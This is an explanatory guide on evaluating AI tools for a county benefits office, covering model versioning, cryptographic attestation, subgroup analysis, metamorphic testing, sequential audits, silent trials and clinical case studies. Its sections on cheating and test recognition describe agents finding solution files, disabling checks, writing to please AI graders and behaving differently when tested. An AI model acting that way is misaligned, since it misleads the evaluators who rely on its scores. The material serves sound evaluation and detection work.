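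Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A county that tested every week and accepted a 5% chance of a false alarm each time would have a 93% chance of at least one in a year. It should require stronger evidence before raising an alarm in any weekly test, and then rerun the held-back files to see whether the change affects the work.

A contract is often more useful than a statistical test for managing changes to the model. The vendor can agree to keep a dated version available for a fixed period, give notice before replacing it, and record a version identifier with every answer. If the county runs the model on its own computers, it can compare the model file's hash (a short code that changes if any part of the file changes) with the one it recorded during the test.

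### Tying a score to a fixed model with hardware or cryptography

A version identifier is still only the vendor's word. Two techniques can provide stronger evidence without giving the buyer a copy of the model.

The first uses a protected area inside a processor, called a trusted execution environment, which keeps other software on the machine from reading or altering what runs there. When the vendor loads the model, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the model and its software and signs it with a secret key built into the chip. The tester checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's public records and records the fingerprint with the score. Later, the county can request a signed fingerprint from the live service and check whether it matches the recorded one.

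This typically slows a large language model by only a few per cent on current chips, but the buyer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the hardware's resistance to tampering. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted signing keys from Intel server hardware with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, but the vendor whose honesty is in question may own that machine.

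The second technique, a zero-knowledge proof, relies on mathematics instead of special hardware. It works in four steps.

1. The vendor publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's parameters. The code reveals nothing useful about them, and the vendor cannot later find different parameters that produce the same code.
2. The tester sends a case, and the vendor runs the model on it.
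3. The vendor returns the answer along with a proof that parameters matching the commitment produce this answer from this input.
4. The tester checks the proof, which takes far less work than running the model and does not reveal the parameters.

*Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs* (South et al., 2024) combines such proofs across a whole dataset, so a vendor can show that a fixed, secret model achieved a stated accuracy. A customer can ask for a proof with a later answer and check it against the same commitment.

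Producing the proofs takes a lot of computing. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 3,000 applications would take about a month on one such machine, and leading models are far larger. Later methods may be faster, but proving every application would still mean paying for much more computing than the tool itself needs. A county could instead ask for proofs on a random sample of live applications, provided the vendor had to commit to every answer before learning which ones would be checked.

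Neither technique shows that the test was any good. A vendor could train a model on the test cases and then validly prove that it scored 99% on them, or test 50 models and publish a proof only for the one that happened to score highest. Neither technique detects wrong reference answers, unrepresentative files, or changes to anything outside the proven part, such as a program that prepares the scans before the model reads them. The buyer gets evidence that a particular model gave particular answers, which is useful mainly when the test is trustworthy but the vendor is not.

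### Systems that cheat on a test

A model can earn a score without doing the task, even when testers run the right version under the right settings. The Network lists several ways this happens: the model searches for a benchmark's answers online, finds a solution file left in the test environment, or disables a check that its program would have failed. The risk is greatest with agents, because they can open files and run commands.

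A model can also write to please the grader without touching the test's files. Mowshowitz, reviewing GPT-6.2 Astra, describes it as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted, and warns users about reward hacking (exploiting the way a task is scored). This is one reviewer's impression and not a measured rate, but a county that used an AI model to grade the tool's letters would need to check whether the tool was writing to please the grader.

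Suppose an agent succeeds in 80 of 100 runs, and the records show that it cheated in 8 of those 80. Its score is 80% if the cheating is ignored, 72% if those runs count as failures, and 78% if they are left out (72 of 92). Leaving them out overstates the agent's ability if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't do. Counting them as failures is safer, although it may slightly understate the ability of an agent that could have done some of those tasks without cheating. The best remedy is to close the loophole and rerun all the tasks, since an agent that found one shortcut may have found others that left fewer traces.

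Testers can prevent some cheating by turning off internet access where the task doesn't need it and by keeping answers and scoring programs off the machine the agent uses. Both precautions can make the test less realistic. If the deployed agent will have internet access, a test without it measures its performance under different conditions, so the tester may need to allow access and check every page the agent opened.

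### Systems that recognise a test

A system may also behave differently because it has detected a test, and this can happen without AI. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. The cars passed the test but polluted far more on the road.

A language model can learn to recognize tests without anyone planning it. Test questions often look artificial, and models learn from text that includes much writing about tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models of the time could tell test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though less well than people could. Later models may well be better at this.

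A model's recognition of a test can invalidate the result only if it changes the model's behaviour. Some models write in their reasoning that they may be under test, and the Network advises testers to report such remarks and discuss how they might have affected the result. It adds that a model may recognise a test without writing any such remark, and that measuring recognition in those cases is an unsolved problem.

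Testers can check whether a system behaves differently when tested by presenting the same cases in two forms, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work. If the county sends 200 applications through a special test account and the same 200 through the normal intake system, the results should differ only by chance. A clear difference would show that something about the test changed the outcome, although the cause might be mundane, such as the test account running a different version. If there is no difference, the model may have recognised both forms as tests, or neither, so matching results are stronger evidence when the second form closely resembles real work.

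### What to look for in the records

Most of these problems don't show up in a final score, but records of individual runs often reveal them. Princeton University argues in its comment on the NIST draft that without full records of what an agent did, testers cannot assess whether it followed its rules along the way. In its researchers' customer-service tests, such records revealed the wrong charges and refunds that the accuracy scores had not shown.

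| In the records | Possible explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Many answers break off at the same length | A limit on output was too low | Raise the limit and rerun all cases |
| Polite refusals scored as wrong answers | Safeguards blocked a harmless task | Whether the same refusals would occur in use |
| Right answers to hard cases after very few steps | The system found the answer instead of working it out | Files and web pages that it opened |
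| Changes to scoring files or checks | Cheating, or a badly protected test | Whether the task gave any reason to touch those files |
| Remarks about being tested | Test recognition | Results on a more realistic version of the case |
| Speed, style or scores shift partway through | A new version, or trouble at the provider | Version identifiers and the times of the runs |

The Network recommends paying particular attention to failed runs and odd results. Testers should read a random sample of the successes too, because a run in which the system cheated usually appears as a success.

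A large test can produce more text than anyone has time to read, so testers often use another AI model to scan the records for cheating. They need to check the scanner's judgments against human ones. If cheating is rare, most of the scanner's flags may be false alarms, as they were for the eye-disease software in the clinic with few ill people. A person therefore has to read the flagged runs before anyone changes the result.

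## Searching for failures that an average hides

A tool that catches 282 of the county's 300 incomplete files has a sensitivity of 94% and passes that part of the test. Suppose a clerk then sorts the same files by type, with these hypothetical results.

| Type of application | Incomplete files | Caught by the tool | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed online | 210 | 205 | 98% |
| Typed on paper, then scanned | 70 | 67 | 96% |
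| Handwritten, then scanned | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| All | 300 | 282 | 94% |

The tool misses half of the incomplete handwritten files, and the average hides this because only one file in 15 is handwritten. Even if the tool had missed all 20 incomplete handwritten files, its overall sensitivity would have been 90.7%. The errors also fall on particular people. Someone without a computer may apply by hand every year and have the application stall each time.

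Researchers in medical imaging call this problem hidden stratification. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) warns that differences in performance between subsets of images can exceed 20%. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger gap, with a cancer classifier only 5% accurate on a group of 738 skin images. Because the test set had 68,496 images, the failures in that group lowered overall accuracy by only about one percentage point.

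### Results by subgroup

The simplest remedy is to report results for each group, but each group needs enough cases. The 20 handwritten files give a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 70%, which rules out a sensitivity of 90%. If the tool had caught 17 of them, the interval would have run from 64% to 95%, too wide to show whether sensitivity reached 90%. A county that expects trouble with handwriting should add extra handwritten files to its sample.

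Groups shrink quickly when traits are combined. Five languages, four ways of applying, three age bands and six kinds of missing document make 360 groups, which is more than the number of incomplete files. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) fits a single statistical model to all the groups and gets reliable estimates even for those with fewer than 25 cases. Any such pooling may hide a failure that occurs in only one combination of traits.

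Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated studies that tested for effects on 20 outcomes when none existed. With the usual 5% threshold, 64% of the studies produced at least one false alarm. The same arithmetic applies to 20 subgroups. Stricter thresholds prevent most false alarms but miss more real differences. When three of the 20 outcomes had real effects, uncorrected tests detected 2.4 of them on average, while tests using the standard Bonferroni correction detected 1.3.

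The software toolbox *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), built for this kind of analysis, lets the user set a minimum group size and limit how many traits to combine. Sutariya and Petersen warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results. A tester who happens to notice poor performance in a group can still investigate it, but should confirm the finding on new cases. The choice of measure also matters. In their analysis of a skin cancer classifier, accuracy differed significantly between groups, but apparently mainly because cancer was more common in some groups than in others.

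Evaluators can't measure performance on a subgroup if nobody recorded the trait that defines it. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) describes three ways to look for these unlabeled subgroups. Experts can list and label likely subgroups in advance, but they will miss any they don't think of. They can also review the system's errors for patterns, but they may overlook a rare type of case. Or an algorithm can sort cases into clusters, which people then have to interpret.

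*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested the third approach on a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. The model was 87% accurate overall and between 80% and 94% accurate in groups defined by recorded traits such as age, sex and the angle of the X-ray. The algorithm sorted the images into 15 clusters, and accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across them. It used only the model's predictions and a general-purpose image model's description of each picture, so a tester could apply it to an opaque system that reports its scores.

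In the worst cluster, the model flagged almost every image, and about four in ten of those flags were wrong. The algorithm sorted images partly by the model's predictions, so a cluster of almost all flagged images is unsurprising, but the high share of false alarms is the useful finding. Two other clusters with similar recorded traits differed by 24 percentage points in sensitivity, and only a specialist looking at the images could try to explain why.

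### Changes that should or should not alter the output

A metamorphic test changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output responds as it should. The tester needs a rule for how the two outputs should be related, but not a reference answer. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example that replacing a word with a synonym should not change whether a system classifies a sentence as positive or negative. The county could use rules like this.

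| Change to the file | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Put the pages in a different order | The result stays the same |
| Replace the applicant's name | The result stays the same |
| Remove the pay slip from a complete file | The tool flags the file |
| Add the only missing document | The flag disappears |

The third rule is especially useful because it turns any complete file into an incomplete one with a known answer. But these files may be easier than real incomplete files, since a real applicant might send last year's pay slip instead of leaving the pay slip out.

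In behavioural testing, the tester lists the abilities that a task requires, such as reading dates or telling a pay slip from a bank statement, and writes a few simple cases for each. A failure then points to a specific weakness.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 such rules from earlier research and applies 36 of them to three language models, including GPT-4. In one test, GPT-4 answered that a statement neither followed from a text nor contradicted it. After a paraphrase, it answered that the statement did follow. Testers could tell that at least one of the answers was wrong without knowing which.

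On average, the models broke the rules in 18% of about 560,000 tests. But only about 60% of the 937 violations the researchers checked by hand were real errors. A reworded sentence may not mean quite the same as the original, for example, so a different answer can be correct. The models are now old, so the 18% is weak evidence about current ones, but violations still need to be checked by hand.

A system can also pass by being consistently wrong. A tool that never flagged anything would satisfy the first two rules in the county's table on every file, so testers need rules that require the output to change as well as rules that forbid it from changing.

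### Degraded inputs and combinations of conditions

In a stress test, the tester makes inputs worse in steps and records where performance breaks down. The county could blur its scans a little more each time, stopping when a clerk can no longer read them. If the tool starts missing documents when clerks can still read them easily, the county has found a weakness. How much that weakness matters depends on how many of the county's real scans are that blurred.

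Real files often have several faults at once, and the number of combinations grows quickly. In *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026), three kinds of change, each with six levels including "none", give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 conditions. A tester can multiply the effects of separate changes only if the changes act independently. In that case, a system that stays correct on 90%, 80% and 70% of cases under three separate changes would be correct on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, under all three. If the changes interact, the true figure can be higher or lower.

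Testers can reduce the work with a covering array, a small set of tests in which every pair of settings occurs at least once. They can also predict the results of untested combinations. TestifAI runs all the tests with one or two changes and trains a statistical model on the results to predict the outcomes of tests with three or four. On five image and language tasks, its estimates of average performance were off by less than 7%, and it needed 60–80% fewer runs of the system. An accurate estimate of average performance can still hide a failure on a particular input.

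*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) studied individual failures in models that answer questions about pictures. It applied five kinds of change to the picture and five to the wording of the question, each at four strengths, giving 400 combinations for each of 1,500 questions. One model correctly answered "black" when the picture was slightly blurred or the question contained a few misread characters, but answered "brown" when both changes were made together.

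For the two Qwen models tested, 26–29% of the questions that survived every change applied alone failed under at least one combination of changes, but fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on those questions failed. If conditions vary at random, the lower figure is closer to the risk for any one request. The higher figure shows how many questions fail under at least one of 400 conditions, which matters more if a user is stuck with one bad combination, such as a poor camera and an unreliable keyboard.

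Testing only the harshest conditions missed some failures. Of the questions that also passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 11–14% failed at some milder combination. With 25 extra tests per question, starting with the combinations that had most often caused failures in other models found about 80% of the vulnerable questions, compared with 65–68% when testers started with the harshest combinations and 53–57% with covering arrays. A buyer who has already tested one product can therefore use its failures to plan the test of the next.

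### Trying to make the system fail

In adversarial testing, often called red-teaming, people try to make a system fail, using each response to design the next attempt. For the county, this might mean asking an experienced clerk to assemble files that look complete but aren't, or checking whether an applicant could mislead the tool. A successful attempt proves that the failure is possible and gives the vendor an example to use in fixing it. The success rate is harder to interpret because it depends on the testers' skill and how long they tried.

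Hand-picked cases cannot show average performance either. With the tool in the first table, a tester who picked half the cases from handwritten files and half from online ones would measure a sensitivity of about 74%, while one who picked only online files would measure 98%. The result depends on the tester's choices as much as on the tool. Weights can correct for uneven sampling only when the tester knows each case's chance of selection, and nobody knows the chance that a clerk would think of a particular file. Choosing cases systematically can also mislead. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) found that test sets designed to cover combinations of conditions did not reproduce the developer's quality figures for an image-recognition system.

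A tester searching for failures may also be tempted to stop as soon as the results look statistically significant. Checking after every ten cases and stopping at the first significant result adds to the false alarms, as weekly checks for a changed model do. In a second simulation by Patra and Jha, where there was no real effect, a single test at the end gave a false alarm in 5.1% of studies. Checking up to 100 times and stopping at the first significant result raised that rate to 37.6%. With no limit on the number of checks, a false alarm typically becomes certain. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) calls this practice "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

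Some methods remain valid no matter how often the tester checks the results. One of these gave false alarms in only 2.2% of the same simulated studies, but it needed more data to detect a real effect. With 200 people in each group, it detected a small effect 21% of the time, compared with 52% for a conventional test planned for that sample size.

### An audit scored as a series of bets

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use a method of this kind to let an auditor search freely and still draw a valid conclusion. The auditor first chooses a performance threshold and a minimum group size, such as 90% accuracy and 5% of all cases. The audit then tests two opposing hypotheses:

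- No group of at least the minimum size falls below the threshold.
- The auditor's search will find such a group within a set number of cases and keep choosing failing groups from then on.

Rejecting the first hypothesis means the system has a failing group. Rejecting the second means it has passed this particular audit. An audit can also end without rejecting either.

To test the first hypothesis, the auditor picks a suspicious group, draws a case from it at random and records whether the system got it right. The choice of group can depend on every earlier result, but not on the result of the case about to be drawn. The auditor is in effect betting that the system's accuracy in the group is well below the threshold, say 70% instead of 90%. The score starts at 1, and each result multiplies it by the probability of that result at 70% divided by its probability at 90%:

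- A failure multiplies the score by 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 3.
- A success multiplies it by 0.7 ÷ 0.9 = 7/9.

The auditor rejects the hypothesis when the score reaches 20. Three failures in a row bring it to 27. Four failures and five successes bring it to 3⁴ × (7/9)⁵, or about 23. With a sixth success, the score would be about 18, too low to reject the hypothesis.

The threshold of 20 relies on the bet being fair. If the system's true accuracy is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. If accuracy is higher, the score shrinks on average. Such a score, starting at 1, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This limit holds however long the audit lasts, so the auditor can check the score after every case and stop at any time.

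If accuracy in the chosen group really is 70%, the score typically reaches 20 after about 20 cases. But the bet works poorly for milder failures, because the score tends to shrink at 85% accuracy, which is still below the threshold. Early successes also delay detection. Twenty in a row reduce the score to about 0.007, and the auditor would then need eight straight failures to reach 20. Zhou and colleagues therefore developed a version that adjusts the assumed accuracy as results come in and spreads the stake over many possible starting points. Among the versions they tried with an auditor that learned as it went, this one detected failures most often.

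Passing takes longer. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of the second hypothesis can be informative until the auditor has used up the set number of cases. After that, a new score rises with each success. If the auditor bets on 98% accuracy against 90%, the score reaches 20 after 36 successes in a row.

One test of the method used simulated results for GPQA's science questions, with the simulated system made weak in chemistry. An auditor that already knew to look in chemistry needed only 15 to 25 cases to show the weakness. An auditor that had to learn from earlier results needed more, but it detected the weakness far more often than auditors that followed a fixed sampling plan. When there was no weakness, none of the methods reported one.

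The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold at 83%, and 11 categories fell below it. The learning auditor had no access to category labels, yet it increasingly selected cases from the weak categories. Across the experiments, the method reached a conclusion with as few as 20 cases.

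The first hypothesis is stricter than it sounds, because a "group" can be any set of cases, even one that nobody could have described in advance. Suppose a system always gives the same answer to the same input and gets 1% of all cases wrong. Those cases and another 4% that it gets right form a group containing 5% of all cases, in which its accuracy is 80%. Taken literally, the hypothesis is therefore false for almost any real system that makes mistakes. The audit is still useful because the auditor has to choose a group before seeing the result, so the score is likely to reach 20 only if the auditor can predict where the errors are.

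How the auditor draws cases also affects what a high score means. If a clerk picks the worst handwritten files instead of a random sample, the score may reflect a problem in a much smaller group than the audit was meant to cover.

The greatest danger is a weak auditor. In the simulations, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had a serious weakness in chemistry. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass certifies the whole system as robust only if the auditor's strategy is sure to find any failing group and the number of cases grows without limit. No real audit fully meets those conditions. A pass from a short audit means that this particular auditor's search did not find a failing group.

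The county can test its auditor before relying on a pass. A colleague could secretly substitute wrong answers for the tool's on one kind of file, such as applications from large households, and see whether the auditor finds the problem. If the auditor misses a planted fault of that size, a pass is weak evidence that the tool has no real fault like it.

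## Trying the system where it will be used, before it counts

The county's tool has now been tested on prepared files, with fixed settings, and by an auditor looking for faults, but no clerk has yet had to act on a flag. In daily use, applications will arrive in whatever state people send them, and a busy clerk will decide whether to trust the tool. Either change can make results worse than they were in testing. The county can check for this by trying the tool in its own office in stages, starting with those in which the tool's mistakes cannot affect any applicant.

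### Why a good result can fail on site

Live cases may differ from test cases. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. Its AUC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, was 0.90 in development but 0.50 on live patients, no better than chance. The live patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the image format had changed. After the team corrected these problems, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.91 on two further sets of live cases. In *AI as an intervention*, Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) point out that comparing the development patients with the live patients beforehand could have saved time and money.

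Live files may also lack information that the test files contained. In unemployment insurance, according to *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), claimants may not know which facts matter legally, and employers may give conclusions without details. An official fills these gaps before deciding the claim. A tool tested on closed files is therefore given the completed record, whereas in use it would be given the first version.

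The people using the tool matter too. Suppose it catches 94% of incomplete files and the clerks alone catch 77%, as in an earlier example. The office's combined rate depends on what the clerks do:

- If they check every file as carefully as before and also act on every correct flag, the office catches about 99%, provided their misses are unrelated to the tool's.
- If they stop checking unflagged files, it catches 94%.
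- If they stop checking unflagged files and wrongly dismiss one correct flag in five, it catches 75%, slightly less than before it bought the tool.

A laboratory test with real users may not predict their behaviour either. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* compared readings of 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, in ordinary screening and in a test. In ordinary screening, radiologists had caught 61% of the cancers (sensitivity) and correctly cleared 98% of the other women (specificity). In the test, sensitivity rose to 81% and specificity fell to 67%. With AI support in the test, sensitivity was 75% and specificity was 86%. Because the radiologists' unaided sensitivity was far higher in the test than in practice, the drop from 81% to 75% may not mean that the AI would make them miss cancers in ordinary screening.

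### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test of the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* recounts that, at the usual alert threshold, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

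In the 2021 result, the model flagged 7% of sepsis patients whom doctors had not treated promptly, counted as a share of all sepsis patients. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, misread this as the model identifying only 7% of sepsis cases. The 7% is arguably more important than the share of cases identified overall, because an alert helps little when the doctor has already acted.

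University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of this timing problem, in which the model seemed to pick up on tests and treatments that doctors had already ordered. The AUC was 0.62 when researchers counted all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.53 when they counted only predictions made before a blood culture, and to 0.47 when they excluded everything after the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis.

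Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Each system had first tuned the model on its own past patients. The new version beat the first at every site. Its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors suspected sepsis, but results still differed considerably between sites.

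| Health system | AUC | Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

If the Michigan hospital had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The last column shows the effect of missing data. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no blood count. Counting those patients as misses would lower Michigan's sensitivity from 60% to about 42%.

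The results also depend on whether the evaluation counts patients or individual scores. At Michigan, 13% of flagged patients had sepsis at some point in their stay, but only 2% of the scores above the threshold came in the four hours before sepsis began. A nurse who has to answer each alert needs the second figure, unless the hospital silences repeated alerts.

### Four stages of local testing

Each stage of local testing answers a question that the previous one could not, usually at greater cost or risk.

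| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past local data | Accuracy on the office's own cases, often within days | Whether live data will arrive complete and on time | The tool fails the acceptance rule |
| Silent trial | Accuracy and technical reliability on live cases | How people will respond to the outputs | Accuracy drops, or too many files never reach the tool |
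| Limited pilot | How a few users respond, and what goes wrong | Whether results are better than they would have been without the tool | Serious harm, or users who accept obvious errors |
| Randomized trial | Whether the tool changes outcomes compared with present practice | Its effect elsewhere, or the effect of a very different version | Harm passes a limit set in advance |

A team can stop a trial without rejecting the product. Kwong and colleagues stopped theirs, found the causes of the problem and tried again on new patients. A trial that might stop early because the results look good needs a statistical method that remains valid when results are checked repeatedly.

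### A silent trial, step by step

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the system runs on live cases while its outputs stay hidden from the people making the decisions. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) screened 891 articles and found 75 that described such trials in medicine. It found no formal guidelines, and the articles varied widely in their terms, their reasons for running a trial and what they reported. Most gave technical measures such as AUC. Far fewer checked outputs against what was true of the patients on site, and the articles included relatively little about how people would use the system. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, an international project called CANAIRI is developing guidance.

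The county could run its trial like this.

1. **Fix the terms.** The county records the tool's version, settings and acceptance rule. At the office's usual volume, collecting 300 incomplete files takes between three and four months, and the vendor agrees not to update the tool during that time.
2. **Run the tool at the right moment.** It reads each application when it would do so in normal use. The county saves a copy of the file exactly as the tool received it.
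3. **Hide the outputs.** Clerks and their supervisors cannot see the flags. One person outside the team can, and follows a written rule for anything urgent.
4. **Check the connections.** In the first week, staff count how many applications reached the tool, how many it failed to process and how long it took. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside hospital record systems, adds that silent running can expose a faulty choice of test cases, such as one based on facts that nobody knows until after the prediction.
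5. **Establish the reference answers.** Clerks label random samples of flagged and unflagged files from the saved copies, again without seeing the flags.
6. **Score everything.** The analysis includes files for which the tool gave no output, and compares the tool with the clerks' ordinary work on the same files. If the county then changes the tool, it tests the new version on new live cases.

Britain's National Health Service has used this approach for a tool that ranks abnormalities on chest X-rays. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how staff reviewed the hidden outputs afterwards and used the findings to choose settings and prepare the safety documents.

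### When treatment changes the outcome

The saved copies in step 2 matter because applicants sometimes send a missing pay slip unprompted. If clerks labelled the file a week later, after the slip had arrived, they would call it complete and count a correct flag as a false alarm.

Medicine has a harder version of this problem, because no saved record shows what would have happened to a patient without treatment. Better ordinary care therefore makes a silent model, whose flags doctors cannot see, look less accurate. Suppose such a model flags 200 patients, 100 of whom would get worse without treatment. Doctors recognise some of these patients anyway and prevent 40 from getting worse. Only 60 then get worse, so the share of flags that appear correct falls from 50% to 30%.

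Live alerts can distort the result in the other direction. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had, among other things, ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, which can make the alert appear correct. They found that sepsis rates stayed close to past levels after the hospitals began using the new model, so a large distortion is unlikely. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts.

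Testers can reduce these errors by recording when each treatment began, scoring only predictions made before it, and asking specialists who have not seen the scores to judge from the records whether the condition was present. Excluding all treated patients would usually make the errors worse, because treated patients tend to be the sickest. Fosset and colleagues also warn that a model retrained on such outcomes may rate high-risk patients as safe, because similar patients recovered when an alert brought them early treatment.

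### The Oxford experiment: good models, poor results with users

A silent trial cannot measure what happens when people use the system. For a chatbot that advises the public, this can matter more than the model's knowledge. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of everyday medical situations. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose among five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever source they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

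| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| AI-simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People who used their normal sources chose the right level of care about as often as those with a chatbot, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

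The transcripts suggest that information was lost both from user to model and from model to user. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. When the models made the right suggestion, users often left it out of their answers. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but one learned that it was an emergency and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

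Cheaper tests did little to predict these problems. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on related medical exam questions while the people using it scored below 20%. The simulated patients did better than real people, and their results for each situation were at best weakly related to the human results.

The experiment took place between August and October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced the three it tested. The participants were also imagining symptoms rather than feeling them. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about present chatbots. Bean and colleagues leave open whether users would do better with better models, and only another test with people could settle that.

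### The Colorado trial: a popular assistant that saved no time

The published trial closest to the county's situation concerns unemployment claims. Officials called adjudicators often have to send follow-up questions before deciding a claim. Stanford researchers and Colorado's labor department built an assistant that suggests topics and drafts the questions. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the assistant on 200 past claims from people who had left their jobs.

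Eight adjudicators alternated between weeks with and without the assistant, starting with one or the other at random. Because each person worked both ways, differences in skill between adjudicators mattered less. They produced 788 drafts. Six reviewers then compared 1,598 pairs of drafts, each pair for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them.

All eight adjudicators called the assistant useful, and six said they would use it regularly. But it saved an average of four seconds per draft, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the reviewers showed no clear preference for the assisted drafts. Adjudicators sent the assistant's draft unchanged 22% of the time and almost never discarded it completely, so they did not seem to trust it blindly or ignore it. Their edits improved the drafts, but on complex claims the editing took up the time the assistant had saved.

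A comparison with past work would have made the assistant look much better. In 90 comparisons with the questions the department had originally sent, reviewers preferred the assistant's unedited drafts 54% of the time and the originals 31%. However, they also preferred what the trial's adjudicators wrote without AI to the originals, by 56% to 26%. These adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, and they had no backlog to clear. They may also have taken more care because they knew they were in a study (the Hawthorne effect). Without the unaided weeks, the department might have credited the AI with all the improvement.

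The assistant seemed to help two adjudicators who said it often suggested topics they would have missed. That is a reason to test it with new staff, but two people are too few to establish a benefit. The trial did not measure whether final decisions became faster or more accurate. *Colorado Puts AI to the Test for Unemployment Claims*, from Arnold Ventures, which helped fund the work, nevertheless refers to a tool that "speeds up unemployment decisions". The trial used small models based on Llama 3 because claims data could not leave the state's secure system. A stronger model might do better.

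Another assistant had better results. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* summarises an evaluation of a chatbot, built by Nava, that explains benefit rules to caseworkers. The evaluation combined a randomised trial with a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. The chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains on the hardest cases, but caseworkers tended to use it less over time. That decline limits how much of the gain an office would keep, and a one-day test would not have shown it.

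### The Swedish mammography trial

A much larger trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram, tested a new way of dividing the work between radiologists and AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results from 105,934 women randomly assigned to standard reading or to reading with AI. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

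Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and the radiologists had less reading to do, according to epocrates. Because women were randomly assigned to the groups, the higher detection rate is good evidence for the combination of software, radiologists and reading rules. It does not show how the software would perform if it read mammograms without radiologists.

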